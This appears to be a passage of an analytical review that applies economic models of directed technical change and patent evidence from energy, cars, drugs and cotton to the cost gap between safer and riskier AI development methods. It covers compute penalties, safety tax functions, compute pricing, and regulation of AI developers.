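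*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the 1983 paper, adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, since buyers may favour whichever technology they think others will choose. The 1983 paper does, however, allow the two technologies to share the market if their improvements eventually run out. Arthur's model also assumes that buyers can't wait for a better version, and that no company owns either technology or cuts its price to win customers. A well-funded firm might save a good technology that these buyers would abandon.

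### Researchers who are slow to switch

In the 2012 model, every scientist can move to the clean sector within a single five-year period without penalty. *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) adds a penalty that makes newcomers less likely to succeed at first and grows with the square of the share of scientists who switch at the same time. The penalty could represent specialised skills that don't transfer, or the trouble new firms have in raising money.

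If a complete switch lowers the newcomers' chance of success by just 5%, the original subsidy, which was calculated without this penalty, is too small to make them switch. They stay in the dirty sector, the gap widens, and the economy ends in the disaster that the subsidy was meant to prevent.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Nowzohour assumes that the government pays the lowest subsidy that would work in the frictionless model, so any overlooked cost makes the subsidy too small. The optimal policy for the 5% case is almost the same as the original, and paying slightly more would fix the problem. With larger frictions, the best policy moves researchers over about 15 years instead of five, with higher taxes and subsidies early on. Adjustment costs therefore strengthen the case for acting early and leaving a margin of error. They also mean that a slow response in the first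 few years doesn't prove the policy has failed.

### Ideas that cross between technologies

The 2012 model has strong path dependence because each sector learns only from itself. If clean researchers can use some of what dirty researchers discover, the gap between the sectors grows more slowly and delay does less damage. The same spillovers would help the dirty sector keep up after research had moved to the clean one, so the clean sector's early lead would be less secure. Both effects weaken the case for a large early push.

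Acemoglu and colleagues show that limited spillovers leave their qualitative results intact, provided the clean sector, once well ahead, can keep advancing mainly on its own knowledge. But spillovers can change which policy a government should rely on. *To Everything There Is a Season* (Hart, 2019) includes them in a model closer to the ones climate economists normally use. In this model, a regulator who can only subsidise research achieves 36% of the potential benefits, while one who can only tax emissions achieves 91%. In the best combined policy, research subsidies still start high and then decline, while the emissions tax keeps rising.

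### Transitions that begin without policy

The price and direct-productivity effects cancel because of a particular assumption about how machines combine with other inputs. *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply* (Lemoine, 2017) relaxes this assumption. In its model, each kind of energy needs a resource and a machine, such as coal and a steam engine. If the two are complements, better engines are of limited use without more coal. As engines improve, the price of the work they do falls steeply, and so does the reward for improving them again. Scientists eventually move to the less developed sector, and energy use later shifts the same way.

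Lemoine cites outside estimates that put the elasticity of substitution between resources and machines at around 0.4, well inside the range where this happens. The model then produces transitions from coal to gas and from gas to renewables without any policy, but they are slow and leave enough fossil fuel in use to cause dangerous warming. Early action is still valuable because it saves time, but a government that acts late has not permanently lost the chance to shift to clean energy.

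Scarcity can have a similar effect. In a version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model where the dirty input depends on an exhaustible resource, the resource's rising price may push research into the clean sector without a subsidy, much as Hicks would have expected. If private owners control the resource, however, its price may rise too slowly to cause this shift.

When clean technologies complement each other, a government can also support the wrong one. *Charging the Transition* (Alsina-Pujols and Hovdahl, 2026) adds energy storage to a climate model of the United States. When storage lags far enough behind, further progress in renewables can reduce the incentive for clean innovation, because more intermittent power is of little use if it can't be stored. In the model, the best policy gives storage priority over renewables. Early support is still justified, but for the bottleneck technology,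 which may not be the one people most want to succeed.

### Subsidies without taxes

The published version of Lemoine's *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply* (2024) reaches a similar result to Hart's, finding that the best emissions tax is twice as valuable as the best research subsidy. A 2020 working-paper version had ranked them the other way round, with the tax alone delivering only 40–60% of the subsidy's benefits. Since the ranking reversed between drafts of one paper, it would be unwise to put much weight on any single ranking.

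The reason a research subsidy can fall short is more robust. The subsidy improves the clean technology without making the dirty one less profitable to use. If the clean technology doesn't fully displace the dirty one, the remaining use of the dirty technology may still cause too much harm. A tax or a rule targets that use directly, and expecting one can also guide research.

Patents in the 2012 model last for one period, so inventors ignore any profit they might make later. Nowzohour's review describes a critique by Greaker and Heggedal in which patents last indefinitely and research subsidies matter less, because inventors can respond today to taxes they expect in the future. In another critique from the review, Mattauch, Creutzig and Edenhofer replace deliberate research with learning through production and find that the best policy has to be permanent. In these models, it is still better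 to act early, but early, credible rules on the harmful technology matter at least as much as early grants for the better one.

### What an AI version would have to assume

Applying the 2012 model to safer and riskier AI methods would first require deciding how easily one can substitute for the other. Two methods that both produce a competent assistant may look interchangeable to a customer. If only one of them can do certain jobs, the elasticity of substitution is lower, and it may vary by use.

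Knowledge would have to stay mostly within each method. Published ideas, shared software and researchers who change jobs all weaken that assumption. Researchers would also have to follow expected profit. The energy literature gives some support for this. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre, 2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices.

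In an AI version of the model, compute would probably replace labour as the shared input that moves to whichever sector is ahead. In the original model, adding labour raises the profits of clean and dirty research in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the direction of research. The same would be true of compute only if it helped the safer and riskier methods equally. If the riskier method gained more from scale, a subsidy for the safer one that was large enough at the start might later be too small.

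The timescale would need its own estimate, because the 40 years in the worked example come from machines that improve by about 2% a year. If the safer method improved faster, it could close the gap sooner, but if the riskier method were also advancing that fast, the gap would widen more quickly during any delay. Someone would also have to be able to afford the subsidy. In the model it is a percentage of what clean research earns, so its cost rises with the size of the industry.

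## Models of the cost gap between safer and riskier AI methods

In the energy models, the gap between clean and dirty machines depends on where scientists choose to work. The gap between a safer AI method and a riskier one depends on that too, but also on how each method scales and how quickly developers buy chips. The calculation below is only an illustration because it mixes measured numbers with invented ones. It has three steps, and the second and third each drop a simplifying assumption made in the previous step.

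### A constant penalty becomes a delay

Suppose a safer method has a compute penalty of k, and its developer and the rival's both increase their training compute g-fold a year. The safer method then reaches each level of performance later than the rival does:

delay in years = ln k / ln g

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a growth rate g of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but notes that data on models since 2024 are scarce. At 4.5-fold growth, a tenfold penalty means a delay of about 1.5 years, and a 100-fold penalty about three. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the penalty, even a large penalty looks survivable. The expense is harder to bear, because a developer facing a tenfold penalty has to buy ten times as much compute to match the rival today.

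A smaller compute budget adds to the delay in the same way. If the safer method's developer also has a fifth of the rival's compute, the combined gap is 50-fold and the delay is 2.6 years. The delay is shorter if both methods benefit equally from algorithmic progress. If that progress triples the value of each unit of compute every year, on top of the growth in compute, the tenfold penalty alone causes a delay of about 11 months.

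In each of these cases the penalty itself stays the same, because this step assumes that k doesn't change with scale.

### A worse scaling exponent

If the safer method gains less from scale than its rival, the penalty grows. Setting the two methods' errors equal, as in the earlier comparison of old and new algorithms, gives:

k = K × C^(b_rival / b_safer − 1)

Here C is the rival's compute and K is a constant. Take 0.093 for the rival's exponent, which is the value measured for the modern Transformer, and 0.080 for the safer method's. The second number is invented, but it lies halfway between the Transformer and the LSTM. With these values the penalty grows about 1.45-fold for every tenfold rise in the rival's compute. If it starts at tenfold and both developers' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it develops like this:

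| Years from now | Compute penalty | Delay behind the rival |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10-fold | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 34-fold | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 115-fold | 3.2 years |

The safer method takes about 14 months to repeat each year of the rival's progress. That ratio depends only on the exponents, so slower growth in compute doesn't improve it. Slower growth would make a fivefold head start last longer, though. Compute has to grow about 20,000-fold to erase that lead, which takes 6.6 years at 4.5-fold annual growth and nearly 11 at 2.5-fold.

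The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the clearest case of a difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, but they also cite several studies that found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers. Ho and colleagues let the exponents in their historical model drift from year to year, and the fitted drift was tiny. A version of the model in which this drift was the only source of algorithmic progress predicted held-out results about as well as a version with no algorithmic progress.

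The two findings can both be right, because a smooth yearly drift poorly describes one abrupt change of architecture. Together they suggest that most changes to a training recipe affect the constant and few affect the exponent. If so, a safer method that keeps the Transformer and alters the recipe will probably face a steady penalty. One that replaces the architecture is more likely to face a growing penalty, or to gain a growing advantage if its exponent is better.

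### When both methods keep improving

Research can also shrink the penalty. Suppose that for each method the compute needed for a given result falls as a power of the cumulative research effort R:

compute needed = constant × R^(−λ)

This is the same form as an experience curve, with λ as the learning exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the effort halves the compute needed. Let n be the growth rate of cumulative effort, measured in logarithms. When the two methods have equal scaling exponents, the safer one gains ground only if:

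λ_safer × n_safer > λ_rival × n_rival

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that λ is about 1 for the leading method, based on the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. They assume that both have about tripled each year, counting staff and experimental compute as research effort. If λ is the same for the safer method, its cumulative research effort must more than triple each year to narrow the gap.

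Even a small programme might meet this condition, because it concerns growth and a small programme can grow quickly. Suppose the safer method starts with 1% of the rival's cumulative effort and increases its own tenfold a year. A tenfold penalty disappears in just under two years, when the safer method still has only a tenth of the rival's cumulative effort. But if the funding then stops while the rival continues as before, the penalty returns and triples every year. The early funding has a lasting effect only if the method has by then attracted enough other research to keep pace with the rival.

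With the unequal exponents from the previous step, the safer method's effort would have to grow faster, about 4.6-fold a year, just to hold the penalty steady. This is because extra compute and better algorithms both move the riskier method further along the part of the curve where the safer method does worse.

Shared knowledge further reduces how fast effort on the safer method must grow. If the exponents are equal and the safer method can use 80% of the rival's yearly improvement (measured in logarithms), its own effort needs to grow by only a little over 25% a year to narrow the gap.

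AI now supplies some of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning AI models writing code, had grown 100-fold in six months. A better model could then help its developer find further improvements, so a lead could grow. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, even on generous assumptions, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised research productivity by about 9%. The gain would have to be about 15% for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, though they think it is rising. The riskier method might not keep this advantage, because researchers working on the safer method could use the riskier method's models as assistants.

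### Whether algorithms have to favour scale

So far the scaling exponents have been fixed properties of the methods. They may partly reflect what researchers decided to work on. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast two ways of combining algorithmic efficiency, A, with training compute, T. The conventional one multiplies them:

capability = A × T

The alternative, which they offer as an extreme case, makes better algorithms useless without enough compute:

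capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone leaves capability unchanged. Doubling T alone raises it to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000. If compute stopped growing at 100, further research on such algorithms could not raise capability above 10,000.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the algorithms of the past decade may look like this because researchers expected compute to keep growing, and so had reason to look for methods that use a lot of it. They had little incentive to find algorithms that only work with more compute than anyone can afford, and couldn't have tested them anyway. If developers expected a lasting limit on compute, they might look for algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This is directed technical change, with compute in the role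 Hicks gave to labour.

A safer method that follows the conventional formula could overtake a scale-hungry rival while compute is capped, then fall behind when the cap is lifted. With compute (T) capped at 100, the rival stops at 10,000, and the safer method passes it once its own A exceeds 100. If T then rises to 200 and the rival's algorithms are already good enough to use it, the rival jumps to 40,000, while a safer method with an A of 150 reaches only 30,000. A limit that developers expect to be temporary might therefore do little, because they would keep preparing for its end.

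The idea is still a conjecture. Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change as future work, and their appendix doesn't model how researchers choose what to work on. The conjecture would fail if learning from data works better at large scale whatever people study, because a compute limit would then slow progress without redirecting it. Even if the conjecture is right, a limit favours methods that use less compute, whether or not they are easy to understand or correct.

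### How the safety tax may change with capability

The cost of safety can also change because more capable systems need different precautions. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) plots this cost, the "safety tax", as a curve showing the ratio of safety investment to capability investment required at each level of a technology's capability. Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals and then need very little further investment. Other problems, such as computer security, keep returning as the technology changes. Many combine the two, requiring a large investment to find a solution and a small permanent one afterward.

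Cotton-Barratt expects the cost of safety to typically peak partway through a technology's development. Weak technologies need little safety work, and mature ones have only the routine cost of running safely. In between, developers have to pay for unfinished safety research. For AI, he places the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. The height of the peak probably matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and what cost remains afterwards.

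He gives 0.1% of capabilities spending as an example of a low peak and 1,000 times capabilities spending as an example of a high one. If all the spending were on training compute and compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the low peak would delay a developer by about six hours and the high peak by 4.6 years. Temporary public support might get developers over a brief high peak, but it would not suit an ongoing problem.

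The framework is a way of organising the question, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't estimate the curve. He allows that it could have several peaks, or no peak above its final level if the safety research is finished early. A new AI paradigm might also make earlier safety work irrelevant. A developer's position on the curve would then no longer depend on its total past investment, and the two-axis picture would stop being useful.

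Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a mathematical reason why part of the tax might fall as models grow. The theory concerns techniques applied to an existing model, so it bears on the add-on route. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this d-dimensional space and each capability to another. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies among the capability directions. At zero, developers can improve safety without affecting capability, and at one they cannot. Under a simple assumption about how models arrange these directions, it is approximately:

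τ ≈ τ₀ + m / d

The constant τ₀ comes from real connections between safety and capability in the data, and scale doesn't remove it. The other term comes from crowding. A model has to fit many features into a limited width, so m capabilities overlap with safety by accident. If m is 100, crowding adds 0.1 to the tax rate at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

But width grows slowly. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule and keep depth in proportion to width, width increases as the sixth root of compute, so ten times the compute cuts the crowding term by only about a third. The term doesn't fall at all if the number of capabilities grows as fast as width. The theory would fail if models don't store safety as a single direction, or if safety training changes them too much for a linear approximation. Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against model width to see whether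 it keeps falling, which would make it an engineering problem, or levels off, which would reflect a real trade-off.

Developers might also avoid paying the safety tax on every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, a forum post, proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such a system cost ten times as much to run and handled 1% of equally sized tasks, the average running cost would rise by 9%. At 100 times the cost, it would roughly double. Someone would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance, and an ordinary system might do harm on a task that looked safe. The approach also saves only on running costs. If a safer system costs much more to train, developers pay the full difference however rarely it is used.

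### How compute prices affect spending on safety

A developer that can afford a safer system may still spend the money on winning. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete for a single prize. Each buys compute at price r and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

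The exponents β and α measure how well performance and safety scale with the compute spent on them. A and B are productivity constants, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and s is its odds of not causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

In this model, when the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α / β. Above that threshold, the extra spending that cheaper compute allows adds more risk through performance than it removes through safety. Doubling spending on both multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Doubling both then reduces odds of nine to one to about 7.6 to one if θ is 1.5, but raises them to about 10.7 to one if θ is 0.5.

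The model takes θ as given, but safety research could lower it. If a technique brought θ below the threshold, falling chip prices would become a benefit instead of a problem, even if developers competed just as hard.

Jensen and colleagues also let the price of compute differ between developers. A large enough discount for one developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer has cheap compute to spare for safety. A smaller discount can raise the chance of disaster by intensifying competition. If θ is moderately high, giving a modest discount to the more productive developer is better than giving it to a laggard, because it relieves some of the competitive pressure on the leader. If θ is very high, no discount is best.

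Favouring the more cautious developer may not always be the best policy. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer who thinks safety is difficult is better than subsidising one who thinks it is trivially easy. But if their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the less cautious one may do more good. The same can happen when the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster. A reckless developer who falls behind gives up much more safety to catch up than a cautious one does.

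Jensen and colleagues used a computer search for equilibria to check each of these claims at many parameter values, but did not prove them. They had some evidence that performance follows a power law in compute, but much less evidence that safety does. Developers in the model can't leave the race or spread their investment over several years. The result about a very large discount depends on the prize being fixed, which gives a developer far ahead no reason to go faster. A company that wants more capable AI sooner might instead use cheap compute to get it.

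### When weak rules reduce safety

Most AI products pass through more than one company, so a rule for one company can change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a general-purpose developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest version of the setup rises with the safety of the final product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

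Suppose they split the revenue equally. In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Working through different rules gives:

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | General-purpose developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist only | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
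| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25. Under the weak rule, the general-purpose developer can add nothing, because the specialist must now reach 0.40 by itself and would still rather do that than leave the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for costs of the same general form, some rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. Stronger rules on both companies can raise safety and both profits, because each company would invest more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the rules assure each that the other will.

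The weak rule is a problem for a safer method because it removes the general-purpose developer's reason to build safety into the underlying AI model, where a replacement for today's leading method would have to go. The rule can backfire only if that developer was already investing in safety, so it can't reduce safety when customers don't pay for it and nobody adds any. The model also leaves out the price of compute and competition from other general-purpose developers, who might win specialists' business by offering a safer starting point.

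### Learning by scaling up and learning by waiting

Rules can also set the pace of development. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo model a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up brings information and profit sooner, but the company can't undo it. Waiting delays the benefits but preserves the option to stop. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it keeps a large share of the gains or ignores some of the harm.

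The best policy in this model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. It gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk it is willing to take. The intuition is that if a company this willing to take risks goes slower than the limit, it has probably found a good reason, and society gains from its restraint. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the limit halfway through. Among policies with the same guarantee, this is true only of the speed limit, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

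Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold when people can also use the time to reduce the danger, for example through AI safety research. They assume that harms are no easier to fix at larger scale and may be harder, which strengthens the case for waiting. The guarantee would not hold if the company were more cautious than society, or if the regulator couldn't observe and limit the technology's scale. They also don't model rival companies or countries, one of which might ignore the cap.

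Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has a single technology, so the limit affects the pace of development but not its direction. A limit on only the riskier method would affect both. If the riskier method's compute could only double each year while the safer method's grew 4.5-fold, the difference would offset a constant tenfold penalty in just under three years. This estimate extends the cost-gap calculation and isn't covered by Koh and Sanguanmoo's proofs.

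### Where the models conflict over cheap compute

If chips became cheaper for everyone, Jensen and colleagues' model would predict either more or less safety, depending on θ. Young's theory gives a reason to welcome larger models, since crowding should fall as width increases. But plentiful compute may also keep researchers working on methods that need so much of it, as Cunningham and colleagues conjecture, which is a reason to worry.

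Some of this disagreement comes from different time horizons. Jensen and colleagues hold the technology fixed and ask how developers divide their spending, while Cunningham and colleagues ask what developers might invent after years of scarcity. Expensive compute could therefore make developers cut safety in the short run, if θ is low, and still push research in a better direction later. None of these models includes both effects, so they can't show which would be larger.

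The models conflict more directly on subsidies. In the clean-energy models, a large enough temporary subsidy redirects research toward clean technology, which seems to support giving cheap compute to a developer with a safer method. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the same kind of subsidy can make the race more dangerous unless it is very large. A clean-research subsidy pays only for improvements to clean machines, whereas a developer can use discounted chips to improve safety, improve performance, or train with the riskier method instead.

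In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing compute prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. For the discounts to influence which method developers choose as well as how much care they take, the audit would have to check what they trained with the discounted compute.

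## Statistical studies of whether research follows prices and subsidies

The models in which a temporary subsidy redirects research all assume that researchers move to more profitable work. Economists have tested this assumption mainly by counting patents, because patent offices have decades of records and classify inventions finely enough to separate electric motors from petrol engines. These studies usually report an elasticity, the percentage change in patents that accompanies a 1% change in a price.

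### Energy prices and American patents

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the 1970s oil crises. He compared energy prices with the share of successful domestic patent applications that went to each of eleven technologies that supply or save energy, such as solar panels, fuel cells and waste-heat reuse. Using shares removes the effect of general changes in how readily inventors apply for patents. Dechezleprêtre's review of the field gives Popp's elasticity as 0.03–0.06 in the short run and 0.35 in the long run, with over half of the effect coming in the first five years. At 0.35, doubling the price of energy would eventually raise these technologies' share of patents by about 27%.

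The main weakness is that every technology faced the same national energy price. A recession or a change in political mood could have affected patents in the same years, and the method can't fully separate those effects from the effect of the price.

Popp adjusted for the usefulness of existing knowledge, which he estimated from how often later patents cited earlier ones. In his 1999 draft, he notes that patenting in most of the technologies he studied peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. He found signs of diminishing returns: new inventions were becoming harder to find. A lasting incentive may therefore produce only a temporary increase in invention.

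Tests in other industries have given mixed results. *Non-Neutral Marginal Research Costs and Induced Innovation* (Lee, Cowan and Shumway, 2015) looked at farm inputs and allowed for research to cost less for some inputs than for others. It found considerable evidence of induced innovation in three of the six pairs of inputs it compared.

### Car makers and the price of fuel

A more convincing test needs companies that face different prices in the same year. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied car makers, which sell in different countries with different fuel taxes. A rise in American fuel prices, for example, matters more to General Motors than to Toyota. They calculated a fuel price for each firm by averaging tax-inclusive prices across countries, with more weight on larger economies and on countries where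 the firm had sought patents before 1986, which they took as a sign of where it expected to sell.

Their data covered 80 patent offices, but they counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which screened out most trivial ones. This left 6,419 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. The main regressions cover 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005 and control for income per person, events that affected everyone in the same year, and lasting differences between firms.

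These are the approximate effects of a 10% increase in each factor:

| Factor | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fuel price | +9.7% | −5.7% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +3.1% | about 0 |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Other firms' clean patents | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other firms' dirty patents | −1.7% | +1.5% |

The last two rows show spillovers between firms. Aghion and colleagues gave more weight to other firms' patents from countries where the firm's inventors worked. A firm whose inventors work in countries with many engine patents tends to produce more engine patents and fewer clean ones.

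The table understates the importance of past patents relative to fuel prices, because patent counts vary much more. A 10% change in fuel prices is substantial, whereas one company can easily have ten times as many engine patents as another. On these estimates, a firm with twice as many past dirty patents as an otherwise identical rival produces about 25% fewer clean patents for each dirty one. Fuel would have to cost about 21% more to offset that difference, and 87% more to offset a tenfold one. An alternative statistical method in the same paper implies that past patents have an even stronger effect, with a 69% price rise needed to offset a doubling, though that result may reflect permanent differences between firms rather than the effect of their history.

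A firm with more dirty patents also produces slightly more clean ones, perhaps because some engineering knowledge carries over. Specialists in dirty technology can help develop clean technology, but they are more useful in their own field.

Concern about the climate might have led governments to tax fuel and also led car makers to develop electric vehicles, without the taxes causing the development. Aghion and colleagues checked this by adding electricity prices to their analysis, since climate concern should have raised those too. Higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents rather than more, as one would expect if companies were responding to the cost of running an electric car.

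The estimated 9.7% effect on clean patents is still uncertain. Under one alternative method, it falls to about 2% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Aghion and colleagues distrust that method because it rules out feedback from a firm's past patents and gives an implausibly large effect on dirty ones. But when they restricted the regressions to 1991–2005, only their preferred method showed a clear increase in clean patents. The two alternatives gave negative but imprecise estimates. Aghion and colleagues call these results "quite comparable" to the main ones, which seems generous. The fall in dirty patents is more consistent. It appears under all three methods in both periods, though it is not always statistically significant. There is therefore better evidence that expensive fuel reduces research on engines than that it increases research on electric cars.

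Customers' attitudes may also provide an incentive. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues found in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* that greener attitudes among buyers, combined with stronger competition between car makers, could raise clean innovation as much as a major increase in fuel prices. Dechezleprêtre's review puts the effect of the changes in attitudes and competition between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012 at the equivalent of a 40% increase in fuel prices.

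### The tax needed for clean patents to overtake dirty ones

Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate the effect of a worldwide carbon tax that raised fuel prices permanently. They projected each firm's patents forward from 2005, adding each year's new patents to the stock of knowledge that shapes the next year's research. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents overtakes the dirty stock well after 2030. Raising fuel prices by 10% still leaves the crossover after 2030, but a 40% increase brings it forward to 2020. If the tax also lowers annual growth in income per person by a quarter of a percentage point, the crossover comes in 2022.

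Most of those 15 years are needed for clean patents to accumulate. According to the estimates used in the simulation, a 40% price rise directly increases the number of clean patents per dirty patent by about 47%. In 2005 inventors applied for roughly 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, so the direct effect would raise that to about 88. The rest of the increase has to come from growing clean knowledge and rising incomes, and the new clean patents then have to outweigh a much larger existing stock of dirty ones.

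When Aghion and colleagues held each firm's knowledge at its 2005 level, the gap between clean and dirty patents without a tax was narrower, but the 40% increase also had much less effect. As in the theory, path dependence makes research harder to redirect at first, but then amplifies the effect of the initial push.

The paper describes its simulation as a rough exploration. The simulation treats the crossover as the point where clean research no longer needs help. That idea comes from the 2012 theoretical model, and the car data don't test it.

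A carbon market is a more direct test than fuel prices. The European Union's scheme covers only plants above a certain size, so Calel and Dechezleprêtre could compare regulated firms with similar firms whose plants were too small. Dechezleprêtre's review reports that the scheme increased low-carbon patenting by 30% among the regulated firms in the comparison. *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* (Hémous, 2024) gives the increase as 10%, even though Hémous co-wrote the review, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

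### Growing drug markets and a cotton shortage

Better products attract more buyers, which makes it hard to tell whether a large market caused an invention or resulted from it. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, then calculated how its potential market changed as those groups grew, shrank or became richer. New drugs can't have caused the baby boom, so these changes in market size were largely independent of medical progress.

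Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and with 4–6% more drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold in the United States. Actual sales also rose by about 4%, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales. The sample contained 2,203 new non-generic drugs, of which 442 had new active ingredients. The main limitation is that the study counts every drug equally, whether it cures a disease or barely improves on an existing treatment, and the extra drugs may have been less valuable than the average one.

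Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, studied a sudden shortage instead. In 1860 British mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The American Civil War cut off most of the American supply, so the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was lower quality and harder to clean. Three types of machine dealt with those difficulties, including gins for removing seeds. Hanlon compared patents for these machines with patents for other spinning machinery.

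According to Hanlon's 2014 draft, simple improvements appeared in the first year of the war, and patents for the three types of machine peaked after three years. One manufacturer went through four gin designs in four years. The machines seem to have worked, since the waste from using Indian cotton fell by 19–30% between 1862 and 1868.

Inventors worked on Indian cotton, the largest existing alternative to American cotton, which had become relatively plentiful. This fits the market-size effect in the later theory, whereas Hicks's idea would suggest inventing ways to use less of the scarce American cotton. The relative price of Indian cotton fell at first but then recovered to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton was still more plentiful compared with American cotton than before the war. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became relatively plentiful, but their relative prices stayed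 low. Observers at the time thought the market for these varieties was too small to justify much new machinery.

Hanlon's evidence comes from one industry in one war, and patenting for Indian cotton stayed high for only a year or two after the fighting ended.

### Paying researchers to change direction

Grants pay for research directly, whereas fuel prices and drug markets influence it through expected sales. Aghion and colleagues found that public research spending had no detectable effect on clean car patents but increased patents for more efficient engines, which they call "grey" because such engines still burn fuel. Most of the public money was for energy efficiency, so this difference may only reflect what governments chose to fund.

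*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. Persuading a scientist to work on even a marginally different topic took substantial funding. According to an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The draft describes a change of this size as small.

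Such grants may still be worth the money. Myers found that they seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the cost of switching. Myers also studied medical researchers who choose their own topics. A company can reassign its staff or hire people who already have the right skills, so it may be able to change direction more cheaply than they can.

Grants probably do the most for researchers who are short of money. Dechezleprêtre's review describes Howell's study of US Department of Energy research grants to small firms, whose applications the department scores. Howell compared firms on either side of the cut-off score and found that grants increased patenting, survival and later venture capital investment. They increased innovation in clean technologies such as hydropower and carbon capture, but had no measurable effect in coal and gas, where firms were probably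 less short of money. Small groups working on safer AI methods may respond to grants as the clean technology firms did.

Research on grants is thinner than research on prices. According to a count cited in Dechezleprêtre's review, only 42 of 1,700 papers on direct funding for innovation used rigorous statistical methods.

### What patents miss

Inventors patent only a small share of their inventions, and most patents are worth very little. Some industries rely on secrecy instead, because a patent reveals the idea to competitors. Patent counts are better suited to studying the car industry, which a survey of American industrial laboratories placed among the top three for how well patents protect inventions. They are less suited to AI, because developers publish many of their techniques and keep others secret. A patent count could therefore miss a large change in the direction of AI research.

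Patents also don't show what companies do with an invention. According to figures that Aghion and colleagues cite, the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while horsepower rose by 80%. Car makers used much of the improvement in engines to make cars more powerful.

A few studies examine products directly. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study of air conditioners sold at Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the air conditioners became much cheaper but not much more efficient. From 1980 to 1990, after energy prices had risen, they became much more efficient while their cost barely changed. This is better evidence than a patent count that incentives changed what people could buy.

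Even if research responds strongly to prices, the new technology may not become dominant, because an elasticity measures the change in research relative to its starting level. If a safer AI method accounts for 2% of research and a subsidy doubles its share, 96% of research still goes elsewhere. The method could also attract many researchers and still scale badly.

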